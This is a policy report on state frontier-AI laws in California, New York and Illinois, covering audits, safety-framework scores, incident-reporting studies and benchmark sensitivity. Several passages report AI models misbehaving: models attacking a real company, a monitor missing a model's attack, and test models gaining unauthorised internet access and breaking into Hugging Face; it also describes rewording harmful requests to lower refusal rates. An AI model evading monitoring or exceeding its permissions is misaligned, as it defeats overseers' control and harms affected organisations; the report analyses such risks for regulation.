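*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The report acknowledges that California still needs more people and organisations able to check what companies disclose.

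New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but only Illinois requires an audit:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

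Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the other two laws have no equivalent of the audit. Other states are preparing for a market in audits but do not yet require developers to buy one. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has passed one law to develop standards for auditors and another to register them, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them.

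### The audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit is mandatory, unlike the outside scrutiny that companies promised in the White House Accord. Companies that break the law face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

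The auditor examines whether the company has written, published and followed a safety framework, and whether it has published the required information about each new model. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous
- safeguards, and how the company reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
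- protection of unreleased models from theft
- risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. This assessment could expose the kind of weakness that BP's auditors faced at Texas City.

The terms are stronger in some respects than those for the assessors at OpenAI. The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, so it cannot legally withhold unfavorable evidence that bears on compliance. It may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy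 allows. The company still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

The larger limitation is that the auditor judges whether a company followed its own framework. The law specifies which subjects the framework must cover but not how safe a model has to be. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to have managers consider the results. If the company runs a weak test and managers glance at the score, an auditor could find that it has complied. Major Holden made the same complaint about audits of railway safety cases.

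### What the published frameworks show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons and any relevant quotations for each of the 780 scores.

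Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion:

| Subject | Median score | Best practice from all 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
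| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The figure in the last column can be much higher than any single company's score. If one company scores 80 per cent for appointing a risk officer and zero for internal audit, and another scores the reverse, each averages 40 per cent. A third company that copied both practices would average 80 per cent.

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could also most easily borrow from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most scored close to zero for looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. All scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

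These laws are harder to enforce when companies word their commitments vaguely. If a company promises to pause training when a model passes more than a fifth of its tests on biological weapons, an auditor can check whether it kept that promise. But a promise that it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues also point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

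The scores describe what companies have written, which may not match what they do, so an 18 per cent score does not mean that a company manages only 18 per cent of its risks. A company could have an excellent internal audit department and not mention it, or describe one that it ignores. The scoring is also partly subjective, and the criteria follow a framework that one of the researchers helped to develop. The study is still good evidence that, in 2025, outsiders could learn little from these documents about when a company would stop.

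### A test against 480 recorded incidents

Another way to judge these legal duties is to check whether companies whose AI systems failed were already doing what the law will require. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) tried this using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. From 1,365 records, the study selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, among other categories.

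The study compared each incident with nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk. A program searched the reports for words such as "recall" or "suspension", which it treated as signs that a company had withdrawn a system. It then classed the company's response under each provision as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or impossible to judge.

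| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report | 82.9% of those where the duty was relevant |
| The company recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |
| The company's own monitoring found the problem | 5.0% (24 incidents) |

The companies often acted, but usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 95 per cent of incidents.

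These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and the researchers say their coding is no substitute for a legal judgement. A missing keyword is also weak evidence about what happened inside a company. If a newspaper reports that hiring software rejected older people but does not mention the vendor's monitoring, the program finds no evidence of monitoring, even if the vendor monitored the software extensively.

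The database also leaves out most of the problems that companies find and fix quietly, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose companies find 600 of 1,000 faults, and only 30 of those become public. Outsiders find the other 400, all of which become public. Companies would then account for 7 per cent of the faults in the database, even though they found 60 per cent of all the faults.

The researchers found that 87.5 per cent of the incidents discovered by internal monitoring (21 of 24) complied at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others (about 24 of 456). The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the coding method probably explains much of it. The program used how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so incidents found by internal monitoring were almost certain to score well. The result does not show that monitoring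 improves anything else a company does.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that when an AI failure becomes public, the public record seldom shows that the company was watching for it. If the AI Act's monitoring plans and incident reports work as intended, researchers who repeat the study in a few years should find much better records.

### The objection in "Beyond Benchmarks"

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism of pre-release tests, arguing that a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, cannot guarantee how a model will behave in use.

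They compare these tests with car crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers can expect it to protect them at 60, because physics explains how speed affects a crash. Nobody has a similar theory for large AI models. A model can pass a test by picking up on an accidental pattern in the questions, and nobody knows which changes to a question will alter the answer.

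To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, such as requests for advice on smuggling drugs. They wrote each one in 20 ways, changing details like punctuation and capital letters but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models, and another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal.

For most models, the gap between the safest and least safe wording was at least 5 percentage points, or about eight of the 160 requests. For Mixtral 8x7B, it reached 20 points. A regulator who happened to test that model with the safest wording would have greatly overestimated its safety.

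The models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may be less sensitive to changes in a prompt. Wording can still matter a great deal, as Anthropic found when it used clearer instructions in a replay of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. Those instructions changed the prompt's meaning, so their effect is less surprising than that of capital letters.

The experiment establishes that a single score is unreliable, but testing before release is still useful. A test revealed the weakness, and a developer could run the same 20 versions before launch. A test can justify more confidence without giving a guarantee, as long as the developer does not claim more than it shows. Beyond test scores, the AI Act has requirements for data, documents, human oversight and monitoring, although regulators still have to decide what "robust" means in practice.

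Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require human supervision of every high-risk use and audits of what the system does in the real world. But human supervisors can overlook things or make mistakes. A recruiter who receives a ranking of 500 applicants will probably read only the top 20 and miss a good candidate in 300th place. The remote adviser who was meant to be a safeguard for a Waymo told it that a school bus was not a school bus. The researchers recognise that people may simply approve whatever the system suggests, and they call for research on how to keep supervisors engaged.

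### How far monitoring answers the objection

Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem because it takes place with real users. The Dublin company can see the job advertisements employers write and the rankings that result, instead of guessing the wording in advance. Monitoring works well when failures are frequent, recognisable and correctable. A fall in the share of women on shortlists meets all three conditions, at least if the employer has not yet filled the jobs.

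Monitoring after release works less well for rare disasters. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer may learn of the failure only when people fall ill. Developers can look for near misses, such as blocked requests, but only if they can recognize them. One of Anthropic's monitors missed almost all of Claude Mythos 5's actions during a real attack.

Even a model that has handled ten million requests safely may fail on a kind of request that nobody has made before. Monitoring therefore reduces the uncertainty that Stanovsky and colleagues describe, mostly for common situations, but does not remove it. For rare and irreversible harms, developers still need tests before release and limits on what the model can do if those tests are wrong.

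### Whether reports reach officials before harm

The European Commission hopes that incident reports will help to "detect risks early", according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. A serious incident is one that has already led to harm, so a report will usually come too late for the first victims, but it can still protect people who would otherwise have been harmed later.

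The US laws are similar. Illinois defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

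Under Illinois law, the theft of a company's most advanced model would not be a reportable incident if nobody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, since it treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, as reportable whether or not anyone is hurt.

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face shows how uncertain the last category is. Nobody was injured, so under the Illinois definitions only deception could have made the event reportable. A lawyer could argue either that the models deceived OpenAI when they restored their message board or that they merely exploited technical flaws. Officials would also have to decide whether the models' conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Illinois defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

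Officials also receive some other information before harm occurs. Large developers in Illinois must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In Europe, companies that have signed the Code send the AI Office a report on each of their models that is among the most capable. But these documents contain a company's own view of its risks, and a company that has misread a warning sign will probably leave it out.

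A law would address this more directly if it required developers to report near misses, such as any test in which a model gains internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's models first gained such access on 26 May, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face. An official who received a report of it could have asked why the tests were continuing.

The duty might bring officials hundreds of trivial reports, and it might lead some companies to look less hard for events that they would then have to disclose. Keeping the reports confidential could reduce the second problem. Illinois already exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and from 2029 it will publish only anonymised totals each year.
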